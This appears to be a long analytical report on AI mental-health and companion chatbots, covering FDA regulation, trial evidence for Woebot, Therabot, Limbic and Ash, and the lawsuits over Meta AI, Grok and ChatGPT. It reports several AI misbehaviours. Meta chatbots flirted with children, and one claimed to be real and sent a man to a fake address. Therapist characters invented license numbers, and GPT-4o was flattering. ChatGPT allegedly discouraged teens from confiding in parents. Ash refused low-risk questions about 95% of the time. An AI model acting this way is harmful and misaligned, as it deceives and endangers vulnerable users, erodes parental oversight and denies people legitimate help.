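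Darcy's plan for the next product suggests that the explanation is sincere. Still, the free app had run for eight years without FDA authorization, so the rules did not obviously force it to close. More likely, the cost of approval kept the company from earning money from a medical version. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* also attributes the closure to a preference for generative chatbots. Woebot Health evidently anticipated that preference. It announced research on language models in July 2023, and its staff ran a randomized trial of a generative version, which Campellone, Flom and colleagues describe in *Safety and User Experience*. The company had to choose between a scripted product that reviewers could check and a generative one that the FDA had not yet said how to test.

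### When a wellness app becomes a medical device

Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. For a November 2025 meeting of its advisers, the FDA defined digital mental health devices as products intended to "diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat, or prevent a psychiatric condition" (*24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to diagnosing or treating a disease, falls outside the definition. Regulators infer the intended use mainly from what a company tells customers on its website, in its ads and in app stores, so two companies could sell identical software under different rules.

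Slingshot AI, a New York start-up, launched Ash in July 2025 as "the first AI designed for therapy" (Pennic, 2025, *Slingshot AI Launches Ash*). The evidence needed to support that claim depends on what "therapy" means.

| | "Therapy" as help with everyday stress | "Therapy" as treatment for depression |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Wellness product | Medical device |
| FDA's role before sale | None | Must authorize the product |
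| Proof that it works | None before sale, though general law forbids deceptive claims | Well-controlled clinical trials |
| Proof that it is safe | None before sale | Software validation, an analysis of hazards, and suitable labeling |

As a wellness claim, the sentence mostly describes Ash's design. Slingshot could support the claim by showing that it trained Ash on therapy transcripts and that clinicians helped shape Ash's replies. The word "first" would be harder to defend, since Woebot had offered CBT exercises since 2017 and researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing a generative therapy chatbot since 2019.

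As a medical claim, the sentence would require evidence that people with depression improve more with Ash than with a suitable alternative. The right-hand column lists the requirements that an FDA official described at the November meeting for existing digital treatments that supplement usual care. She added that generative products raise further questions, including what the comparison group should receive. The consumer group Public Citizen wants at least two randomized trials before approval, perhaps comparing the product with licensed therapists or drugs, according to its publication Worst Pills, Best Pills.

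No company has met this standard yet. According to Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026), published by the maker of a wellness app, the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries on September 29, 2026, and none was a generative product for a mental health condition. The agency had also issued no guidance since the meeting. RAPS reported that the FDA's advisers had been reluctant to recommend such products for higher-risk patients without a clinician's supervision.

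The FDA has cleared one medical app that uses a language model to talk with patients, UpDoc's diabetes app. According to the law firm Steptoe, the model handles only the conversation, and a fixed algorithm handles the insulin dosing. A therapy company would find it hard to copy this design, because in therapy the conversation is the treatment.

In September 2025 Slingshot stopped marketing Ash as a therapy chatbot and began promoting it for "mental health and emotional well-being," according to The Star's *Are AI therapy chatbots safe to use?* (2025). By August 2026 its website advertised round-the-clock emotional support (ClearHealthCosts, 2026). The new wording made Ash sound more like a wellness product but did not change the app's responses to users who are depressed.

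### Ash's withdrawal from Illinois and Britain

Neil Parikh, a co-founder of the mattress company Casper, and the AI researcher Daniel Cahn had raised $93 million for Slingshot by the time it launched Ash, according to Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025). The investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which had also backed Character.AI. Slingshot spent 18 months developing Ash, tested it with 50,000 early users and released it for free.

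Within weeks, Illinois banned AI therapy. Fortune (2025) reported that Slingshot blocked Ash there and showed anyone who downloaded it a message urging them to email their legislators about "misguided legislation." The co-founder of Earkick, a similar app, argued instead that "we're not diagnosing." Rhode Island passed its own ban in June 2026.

In January 2026, Slingshot told British users that Ash would no longer be available because it might break regulations. Aguilar (2026) writes in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?* that companies in the United Kingdom have little room to avoid medical device rules by calling a product "wellness". That label had helped in most of the United States.

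Slingshot complained that Illinois had banned apps like Ash while leaving general chatbots alone. The complaint has some merit, because a depressed person in Illinois can still talk to ChatGPT. But calling a product therapy invites people to use it instead of treatment, which is a good reason to hold the company to a higher standard. Slingshot had also called Ash therapy before testing it in a clinical trial.

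### What the trials found

Trials of these products usually report an effect size called Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Of the studies in the table, only Ash's had no comparison group.

| Product | People | Compared with | Length | Result |
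|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot, 2017 | 70 | Written information about depression | 2 weeks | Less depression (*d* ≈ 0.44), no difference in anxiety |
| Therabot, 2025 | 210 | No access to the chatbot | 4 weeks, with a follow-up at 8 | Fewer symptoms |
| Limbic Care, 2026 | 540 | A digital workbook | 6 weeks | Much more use, no clear difference in symptoms |
| ChatMind, 2026 | 147 | ChatGPT, or nothing | 3 weeks | Less depression than with nothing, no clear difference from ChatGPT |
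| Ash, 2025–2026 | 299 | No comparison group | Up to 12 months | Symptoms fell, but the cause is unclear |

The chatbots did better than no treatment or plain information, at least for depression. They had no clear advantage over a workbook with the same exercises, or over ChatGPT.

Woebot's early trial is now mainly of historical interest. The participants were 18 to 28 years old, according to Darcy's slides for the *National Academies AI and Neuroscience Workshop*. The trial lasted two weeks, which is a short time in the course of a depression.

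Therabot, Dartmouth's chatbot, had a stronger trial. All 210 participants had major depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and the researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot as much as they liked for four weeks, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). In the Therabot group, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% and anxiety symptoms by 31%, the college reported in *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. These changes since the start of the study include any improvement that would have happened anyway, but Therabot users also did better than the comparison group.

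Therabot also had a protection that commercial apps usually lack. A person monitored every interaction and intervened if a reply was harmful or not based on evidence, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*. If a reviewer earning $30 an hour spent two minutes a day on each user (invented figures), monitoring would cost $30 per user a month, more than a $20 ChatGPT subscription. An unsupervised app may work just as well, but the trial is not evidence of that. In July 2026 Therabot was still under development at Dartmouth.

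The other trials tested products closer to those available to the public. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, compared the Limbic Care app with a workbook that taught the same material. People opened the app 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but their depression and anxiety improved by about the same amount. A company that judged the app by engagement would have considered it a great success. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic, which makes the result more believable because it is partly unflattering to the company.

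*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial most relevant to the choice between specialized and general chatbots. The researchers assigned 44 people to ChatMind, a commercial therapy chatbot, 60 to ChatGPT and 43 to neither. Depression fell more in both chatbot groups than in the group given neither, by *d* = 0.47 with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either chatbot, and none of the participants was receiving psychiatric treatment. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Part of that gap may be due to measurement, because the researchers tracked ChatMind sessions through the app but relied on ChatGPT users to confirm their own.

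### Slingshot's evidence for Ash

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, tested Ash itself. The researchers included employees of its maker, Slingshot. They followed American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by *d* = 0.93, or very roughly 4.6 points on a 27-point scale.

Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of this was due to Ash. Hull and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the improvement was much larger than the usual placebo effect for digital treatments, about 0.28. That figure comes from different people in different studies, so it is a weak substitute for a control group. The sample also included only people who completed at least one follow-up, so it left out anyone who gave up immediately.

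Individual results also varied widely around the average, and the researchers classified 57.2% of participants as non-responders. Improvements lasted for 12 months, even though the median participant sent no messages in the second half of the year. Either the first weeks of use had a lasting benefit, or many of these people would have recovered without Ash.

The safety results are encouraging but less conclusive than they look. Ash's software flagged possible crises in 76 of 7,493 sessions, and clinicians agreed that it had responded appropriately each time. They also checked 1,200 random sessions for missed crises and found none. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.25% (3 ÷ 1,200), or 19 missed crises in the whole study, which would mean the software caught only 80% of crises. The study also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe addiction, who can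 still download wellness apps.

Two later studies add little evidence about cause and effect. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma, 2026) tracked changes in users over four weeks, again without a control group. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) found that active Ash users reported better health and functioning at work than people who had registered but not become active. The second group may have been too ill or too busy to start using it.

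Company ties are common in this research, and one affects the evidence on how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Julian De Freitas led the test in which Flourish was the only app with no manipulative replies. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discloses that he advises Flourish's maker and owns shares in it. This doesn't invalidate the result, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, which they can do by saying goodbye to the app.

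### Pi, a kind chatbot without a business model

Inflection AI launched Pi in May 2023 as a personal assistant and companion. Its chief executive was Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. A month later, Inflection raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia and Bill Gates, bringing its total funding to $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2023).

Pi was designed to be supportive and had a million daily users by March 2024, but Suleyman said Inflection had not found an effective business model, Fortune (2024) reported. The company had raised $1.5 billion, or $1,500 for each of those users. Even if all of them had paid a hypothetical $10 a month, annual revenue would have been $120 million, or 8% of the money raised.

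That month Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees. It also agreed to pay about $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI five months later.

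Mascarenhas and Holmes reported that Inflection told investors they would get back more than they had invested. The $650 million was less than half of what Inflection had raised, so the promise must also have depended on other money, perhaps unspent cash or future licensing income. The company then turned from consumers to large businesses, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*.

Inflection didn't present Pi as a medical treatment, so it didn't have to pay for clinical trials or FDA approval. That makes Pi a poor example of a careful product failing because of the cost of being careful. Inflection's more likely problem was that it spent heavily on its own large models without a way to earn the money back.

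### Other reasons the products struggled

About 3 in 10 teenagers and young adults use AI for mental health support, according to surveys cited by Common Sense Media (2026), so weak demand for emotional support is not a convincing explanation. Demand for a separate app may be much weaker. New Atlas' *Therapy shock* credits Woebot with more than two million conversations. If that count and TIME's figure of 1.5 million users are from about the same time, Woebot had little more than one conversation per user.

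Low retention is also hard to interpret for emotional-support chatbots. In the Ash study, the median participant sent about 51 messages a week during the first six weeks and 1.5 a week over the next few months. Some lost interest, but others may have stopped because they felt better and no longer needed help. Good therapists also expect patients to leave when they recover. A company that needs renewals loses a customer whether the user recovers or gives up in frustration.

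Improvements in general models explain more. A user who already has ChatGPT can talk about a bad day without installing anything, and Kuta and colleagues' trial gives little reason to think that a specialized app would help more with mild problems. But the popularity of generative chatbots does not prove that they treat people better than scripted ones do. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* that few studies had compared the two directly.

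Specialized chatbots may have a bigger advantage in safety. In Hull and colleagues' simulated conversations, Ash had a risk score of 1.39, compared with a median of 4.48 for nine leading general models. Users cannot see this advantage, but may well notice the caution behind it. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), also co-written by Slingshot employees, tested Ash on 30 questions of varying risk, each asked 100 times. Ash answered the most dangerous questions directly only 0.17% of the time, but it also answered the least dangerous ones directly only about 5% of the time. Someone with a harmless question may find ChatGPT more helpful, which is one way caution could slow growth.

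The companies also made questionable choices. Woebot Health gave its app away while pursuing an expensive route to a medical product. Slingshot initially advertised therapy, then stopped using the word two months later.

Safety concerns can also end a product. Joe Braidwood, co-founder of the therapy app Yara AI, shut it down in 2025 after concluding that such chatbots are dangerous for people in crisis, as Lazzaro (2025) reported in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*. *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025) quotes Braidwood as saying "Not just inadequate. Dangerous." If the founders most worried about safety leave the market, the remaining apps will tend to be owned by less cautious people.

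The rules put careful companies at a disadvantage because most of the burden falls on whoever claims to treat an illness, even if far more people in distress use a general chatbot. But it is not yet clear how much users lose when a specialized product closes. A randomized trial of Ash against ChatGPT would help answer that. Detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations takes roughly 16/*d*² people per group, so a trial that could detect a modest advantage of 0.3 would need about 360 people in total, plus extra for dropouts, compared with the 299 Slingshot has already followed.

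## Meta AI, a chatbot inside an advertising company

Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which billions of people already used, whereas the makers of Woebot and Ash had to persuade people to install a separate app. Meta also added chatbot characters with names and personalities, including many that users created. Advertising pays for most of this, and PPC Land put Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion for the second quarter of 2026.

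Meta did not build its chatbot's reputation on safety, so comparing it with companies that did is a rough test of how much safety branding matters. If the branding reflects a real difference in priorities, Meta should have behaved noticeably worse than those companies.

The test is imperfect because Meta has made many safety claims about its social networks. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law. According to WTOP (2026), the jurors considered whether statements by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and two other executives had misled users about safety.

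### What the internal standards allowed

In August 2025 Horwitz reported for Reuters on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards." It gave the people building and training Meta's chatbots standards for acceptable replies. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

The 200-page document had a section on users who describe themselves as children. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual," according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. A chatbot could call a child's body "a work of art." *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes that it could not describe sexual actions to a child during role-play. Other rules let chatbots help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Chatbots could also invent information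 if they added a disclaimer, PC Gamer reported.

Under the standards, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable." That distinction is fair but only somewhat reassuring, because training can still favor a merely acceptable reply if users enjoy it.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic role-play with children. A spokesperson called those passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies," admitted Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently, and said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about.

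Some of the people who approved the 200-page document may not have known about its worst examples, but these were in a section about children, where a careful reviewer would have looked first. A September 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticized Meta for leaving the rules in place until the press found them. The senator had already written to Zuckerberg about chatbots two years earlier.

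The standards also showed a legal difference between a chatbot and a social network. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, who studies online speech at Stanford Law School, distinguished between letting a user post troubling content and producing it. Meta has long defended itself by saying that other people write what appears on Facebook, but that defense is much weaker when Meta's own model writes the message.

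Adults were at risk too. A cognitively impaired man died after a fall while hurrying to meet "Big sis Billie," a Meta chatbot that had flirted with him and given him a fake address in New York. His death doesn't show how often such things happen, but it does show that a chatbot's claim to be real can be dangerous even in a conversation that isn't sexually explicit.

### What executives decided about minors

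In January 2026, shortly before the trial, Reuters reported on internal messages New Mexico's lawyers had obtained about how Meta set these limits. Two years earlier, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, had written that he did not think letting adults create romantic characters under 18 was "advisable or defensible." Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed.

According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted the company to be less restrictive than staff had proposed and to emphasize "choice and non-censorship." He did want to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers, according to another message. In March an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed for a parental control to switch the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

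Meta accused the state of cherry-picking the messages. Some caution is reasonable, since the state was Meta's opponent in court and the messages it chose are mostly other people's accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted. They also give freedom of choice as the reason, not engagement. The clearest evidence of a competitive motive comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg had told employees he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta disputed the suggestion that he had resisted safeguards.

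The documents about the social networks are more explicit about engagement. PPC Land describes a May 2020 presentation that connected fewer notifications with fewer sessions, and fewer sessions with less time spent on Instagram, so Meta evidently understood that restraint would reduce engagement.

At Meta, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, the responsible staff raised doubts and the company went ahead. But OpenAI reversed its decision within days, while Meta had permitted romantic chats with children in its written rules and removed that permission only after a reporter contacted the company. There isn't enough evidence to conclude that safety branding explains the difference, because Character.AI also presented itself as safe for teenagers and nobody has published its equivalent internal rules.

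### Zuckerberg's argument about friendship

Zuckerberg has made an unusually direct case for AI companions. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants more, perhaps 15. He thought AI would probably not replace in-person friendships, which he considered better when people can have them, but said that many people don't have them. He expected the stigma around AI companions to fade as society found words for their value.

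The average American may well have more than three close friends, since 38% of adults in a 2023 Pew survey said they had five or more. Some people do need more company, though. Someone who is housebound, or who works nights in a new city, may get more from an evening with a chatbot than from an evening alone.

A more serious objection to the argument is that a shortage of friends does not show that a chatbot can make up for it. A friend can ask for help, disagree with you at some risk to themselves, and introduce you to other people. The trials of ChatGPT and companion apps suggest that a conversation can relieve loneliness for a while without giving anyone a fuller social life, and that it may take up time that could have gone to other people.

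Meta also has a commercial interest in AI companions. In the federal antitrust case over Instagram and WhatsApp, which Meta won in November 2025, the judge found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook viewing friends' content, and 7% on Instagram. Meta had moved both apps toward recommended videos because people watched them. It might also let engagement guide how it develops companions, even if its chief executive sincerely wants to reduce loneliness.

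### Using conversations to choose ads

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI products to personalize the posts and ads they see. The policy took effect on December 16. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots.

Users could adjust their general ad preferences, but they could not opt out of this use of their chats while still using Meta AI. At first the policy did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, which have stricter privacy rules. The policy covered Meta AI chats on WhatsApp only if the user had connected WhatsApp to the same account center as Facebook or Instagram.

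Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, race or ethnicity, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. The list largely follows the categories that European privacy law treats as sensitive. It omits much of what people tell a companion chatbot, including loneliness, grief and debt, all of which OpenAI's later ad rules address.

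Meta can earn money from a chat without placing an ad in it, because the chat makes ads in the feed more valuable. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user brings in $200 a year from ads and sends the chatbot 400 messages in that time, which cost half a cent each to answer. The chats cost Meta $2. If they make the user's ads 2% more valuable, Meta earns another $4 in ad revenue.

On these assumptions, a single message about a new baby or a planned move could be worth more than a hundred jokes. Meta therefore has a reason to want users to disclose personal details as well as to talk for longer. A companion that seems to care about users' lives is good at getting them to do both. There is no public evidence that Meta trains its chatbots to draw out commercially useful details, but users have no way to check.

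Meta was at least fairly open about the policy, announcing the change more than two months ahead and notifying users. Unlike OpenAI, it did not have to reconcile ads with earlier promises of a neutral assistant, because few people expected Meta to leave such data unused.

### Therapist characters and the Texas inquiry

Meta's AI Studio, which opened to the American public in 2024, lets people create and share chatbot characters, and some users made "therapists." In April 2025 the technology news site 404 Media found that several of these characters claimed to be licensed and invented license numbers when asked for proof. In June the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC and state officials to investigate Meta and Character.AI over such characters.

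Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an inquiry into both companies on August 18, 2025, four days after the Reuters report. He suspected them of deceptively marketing chatbots as mental health tools. He also objected that the chatbots presented conversations as confidential while the terms of service allowed the companies to record the chats and use them for targeted advertising.

Meta replied that it labels its AIs clearly, that they are not licensed professionals, and that it designs its models to direct people to qualified help when appropriate. The label identifies the chatbot as software but does little to counter a character's false claim to hold a license, which directly contradicts Meta's disclaimer.

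Rules that depend on what a company claims about its product are hard to apply to this case. Slingshot stopped calling Ash therapy, while on Meta's platform anyone could type "therapist" into a form and get a chatbot that claimed credentials. Meta's own model wrote the false answers, although Meta could say that a user chose the role.

### Limits on teenagers' access

Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, or to have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. The chatbots would instead point teenagers to expert resources. Meta also temporarily limited teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity.

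In October 2025 Meta announced parental controls, including ways for parents to turn off a teenager's private chats with AI characters and to see a summary of the topics the teenager had discussed. These resembled the controls that employees had asked for in early 2024. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready, though teenagers could still use the main Meta AI assistant.

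The suspension came about two months after Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors and days before the New Mexico trial. Like Character.AI, Meta made its largest change under heavy legal pressure. But the change cost Meta much less because its characters were a small addition to a very profitable business.

### New Mexico's ban on romantic chatbots

Fortune (2026) reported that New Mexico's case began in 2023, when undercover investigators set up a profile of a 13-year-old girl and adults quickly sent it sexual material. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, to decide whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) covers both trials.

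On August 6, 2026, Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to prohibit users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with chatbots. Meta must also stop adults from prompting chatbots to simulate such interactions with someone under 18, a use close to what Sinha had objected to in 2024.

Biedscheid wrote that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining that teenagers get around its safety tools, and then "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use the chatbots as intended. Since Meta knew that its users test limits, it could reasonably be expected to plan for that.

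The order applies only in New Mexico, where Instagram had about 195,000 users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024, and it excludes WhatsApp, which also carries Meta AI. Meta has no deadline to introduce the measures and plans to appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The ban also depends on Meta knowing who is under 18. If Meta cannot estimate someone's age precisely, the order requires it to treat that person as a minor until they verify their age.

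### What the national settlement requires of chatbots

Less than three weeks later, Meta settled with nearly every other state. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported. The states had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by young people and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

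The settlement does not ban romantic or sexualized chatbot conversations with minors, as New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, pointed out to Gioino (2026) in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. Meta's list of the new protections, in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), does not mention chatbots, though some of the general terms could still affect them.

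| Term of the settlement | Possible effect on chatbots |
|---|---|
| A default two-hour daily limit for teenagers, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. | Unclear, because direct messages are exempt |
| A system for telling under-13s, teenagers and adults apart within a year | Would help Meta enforce any age limit on chatbots |
| A ban on misleading statements about safety features | Might cover claims about chatbot safeguards |
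| An independent auditor | Checks only whether Meta follows the settlement |

The exemption for direct messages could also cover chatbots. Meta says it lets teenagers stay in touch with friends and family, but Instagram has put chats with AI characters in the same inbox as chats with people. If Meta counts those chats as direct messages and lets teenagers use the characters again, a 14-year-old who cannot scroll at 1 a.m. could still talk to a chatbot.

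OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) quotes the settlement's ban on misleading statements. This may be the most useful term for chatbots, though its reach depends on what counts as a safety feature. The auditor will have broad access to internal documents, but its recommendations are mostly non-binding and the states apparently have to keep its reports confidential, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Parents may therefore learn little from the audits.

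Timing may help explain why New Mexico obtained rules for chatbots and the other states did not. Axios (2025) reported that by August 2025 the parties in the federal case had finished exchanging evidence, while Torrez was still collecting documents from Meta. News of the content standards came out that month, in time for his case.

The payments are large but manageable for Meta. It will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, and another $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits and make matching payments. The guaranteed payments average $1.27 billion a year, roughly two days of Meta's advertising revenue at its mid-2026 rate. The limits on teenagers' time may cost Meta more in the long run because they reduce the engagement it sells to advertisers.

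State officials consider the matter unfinished. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Torrez was already working on bills that would cover chatbots (Fortune, 2026). By October, eight states had sued OpenAI, and Bernard and Hendrix compare their claims to those against Meta.

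### Muse and the accounts it connects to

Muse, Meta's newest consumer product, is a personal agent, which requires more trust than a chatbot does. It competes with OpenAI's Dots. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg said on October 21, 2026, that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half.

A personal agent is most useful when it can see a person's email, calendar and purchases, which reveal far more than a chat about hiking. General assurances that such an agent is safe and private would leave open the main question of whether Meta may use this information to choose ads. The 2025 policy covered "interactions with AI at Meta," a phrase broad enough to include an agent unless Meta exempts it. A specific promise not to use data from connected accounts for ad targeting would be easy to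 understand, and an outside auditor could check it.

### Grok's companions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further than Meta and made loose restrictions a selling point. In July 2025 it gave paying users of its chatbot, Grok, animated companions such as Ani, a flirtatious anime character who became more sexual as users built up her affection score. It added a "spicy" setting for generated images and videos soon afterward. That August, 44 attorneys general warned xAI, Meta and other AI companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children. The strongest regulatory response came in January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualized pictures of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations, and xAI restricted the editing of pictures of real people. These actions mainly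 concerned images, and the companions themselves drew less attention. Consumer protection law may also have less purchase on them, because a company that advertises few restrictions makes fewer safety claims that a court could find deceptive.

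## Lawsuits that treat safety claims as promises to consumers

OpenAI has made many more safety claims than xAI, and at least ten states are now suing the company partly over those claims. To win on deception, a state has to show that OpenAI misled people about something that mattered to their decisions, but it does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. No court has yet decided whether the states' allegations are true.

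### How a marketing statement becomes a legal liability

Each state has its own consumer protection law, and most resemble the federal law that the FTC enforces. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- A company's statement, omission or conduct is likely to mislead people.
- Those people are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances. If an ad targets teenagers, the question is how a reasonable teenager would understand it.
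- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

The company does not have to intend the deception. Florida's test, quoted in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, is similar but requires that the practice mislead consumers to their "detriment."

A company can reply that its words were puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to treat as fact. "The friendliest chatbot in the world" is puffery, while "we delete your chats after 30 days" is a factual claim. Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In 2000 a US appeals court held that the pizza chain Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but became misleading when used alongside specific claims about sauce and dough. Papa John's still won because its rival had not shown that the claim affected anyone's choice.

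A practice can also be unlawful because it is unfair, even without a false statement. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Florida uses both this test and an older one, which covers practices that are "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous" or substantially harmful.

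Florida argues that the harms of using ChatGPT outweigh any benefits, which is hard to prove about a product that hundreds of millions of people choose to use. It would probably have a stronger case if it argued that the harms of a single practice, such as letting people use ChatGPT without proof of age, outweigh that practice's benefits. Unfairness doesn't depend on motive, so OpenAI's explanation that it made GPT-4o flattering by accident is a better defense against a charge of manipulation than one of unfairness.

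### The eight suits of October 14

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share outside lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, as Bernard and Hendrix found. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, about a harmful product. They also object to claims that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable, and to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app.

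Montana's complaint adds claims under the state's privacy law, and Iowa's has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported that Arizona alleges ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told the chatbot. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reported that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

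Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). More states may follow. Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that New York had served OpenAI with a subpoena in June on behalf of a 42-state coalition.

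The states' lawyers may have commercial incentives too. Steven Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, recommended hiring a law firm for a contingent fee, which normally means the firm gets a share of any money it wins. This lets a small state sue a very rich company, but it may lead the lawyers to care more about a large payment than about better safeguards.

At the announcement, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted a recent interview in which Altman said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Jurors may dislike the remark, but it is better evidence of recklessness than of deception, because a chief executive who says publicly that bad things will happen is, if anything, warning customers.

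OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections," that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry. Fortune noted that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That could weaken the case for ordering new safeguards, though it would not excuse past deception. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and a week before they sued, Common Sense Media said that some of that version's protections did not work as intended.

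### What Florida calls false

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman personally. Its 83-page complaint makes many of the same allegations as the October suits. The last column of the table gives the point OpenAI is most likely to dispute.

| Claim that Florida calls false | Evidence in the complaint | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of its computing power but gave it 1–2%, and the team's former head said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Whether a mission statement is puffery |
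| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Researchers posing as teenagers got plans for drug use and self-injury, and a 16-year-old died by suicide after long conversations | What "helps" promises, and what the product did when OpenAI made the claim |
| ChatGPT can handle complex tasks, such as running a 2,000-acre farm | Chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about world events, and courts fined lawyers who cited cases ChatGPT had invented | Whether ads must repeat ChatGPT's own warning that it makes mistakes |
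| ChatGPT has human characteristics | It calls itself "I" and uses emotional language | Whether a reasonable user takes this literally |
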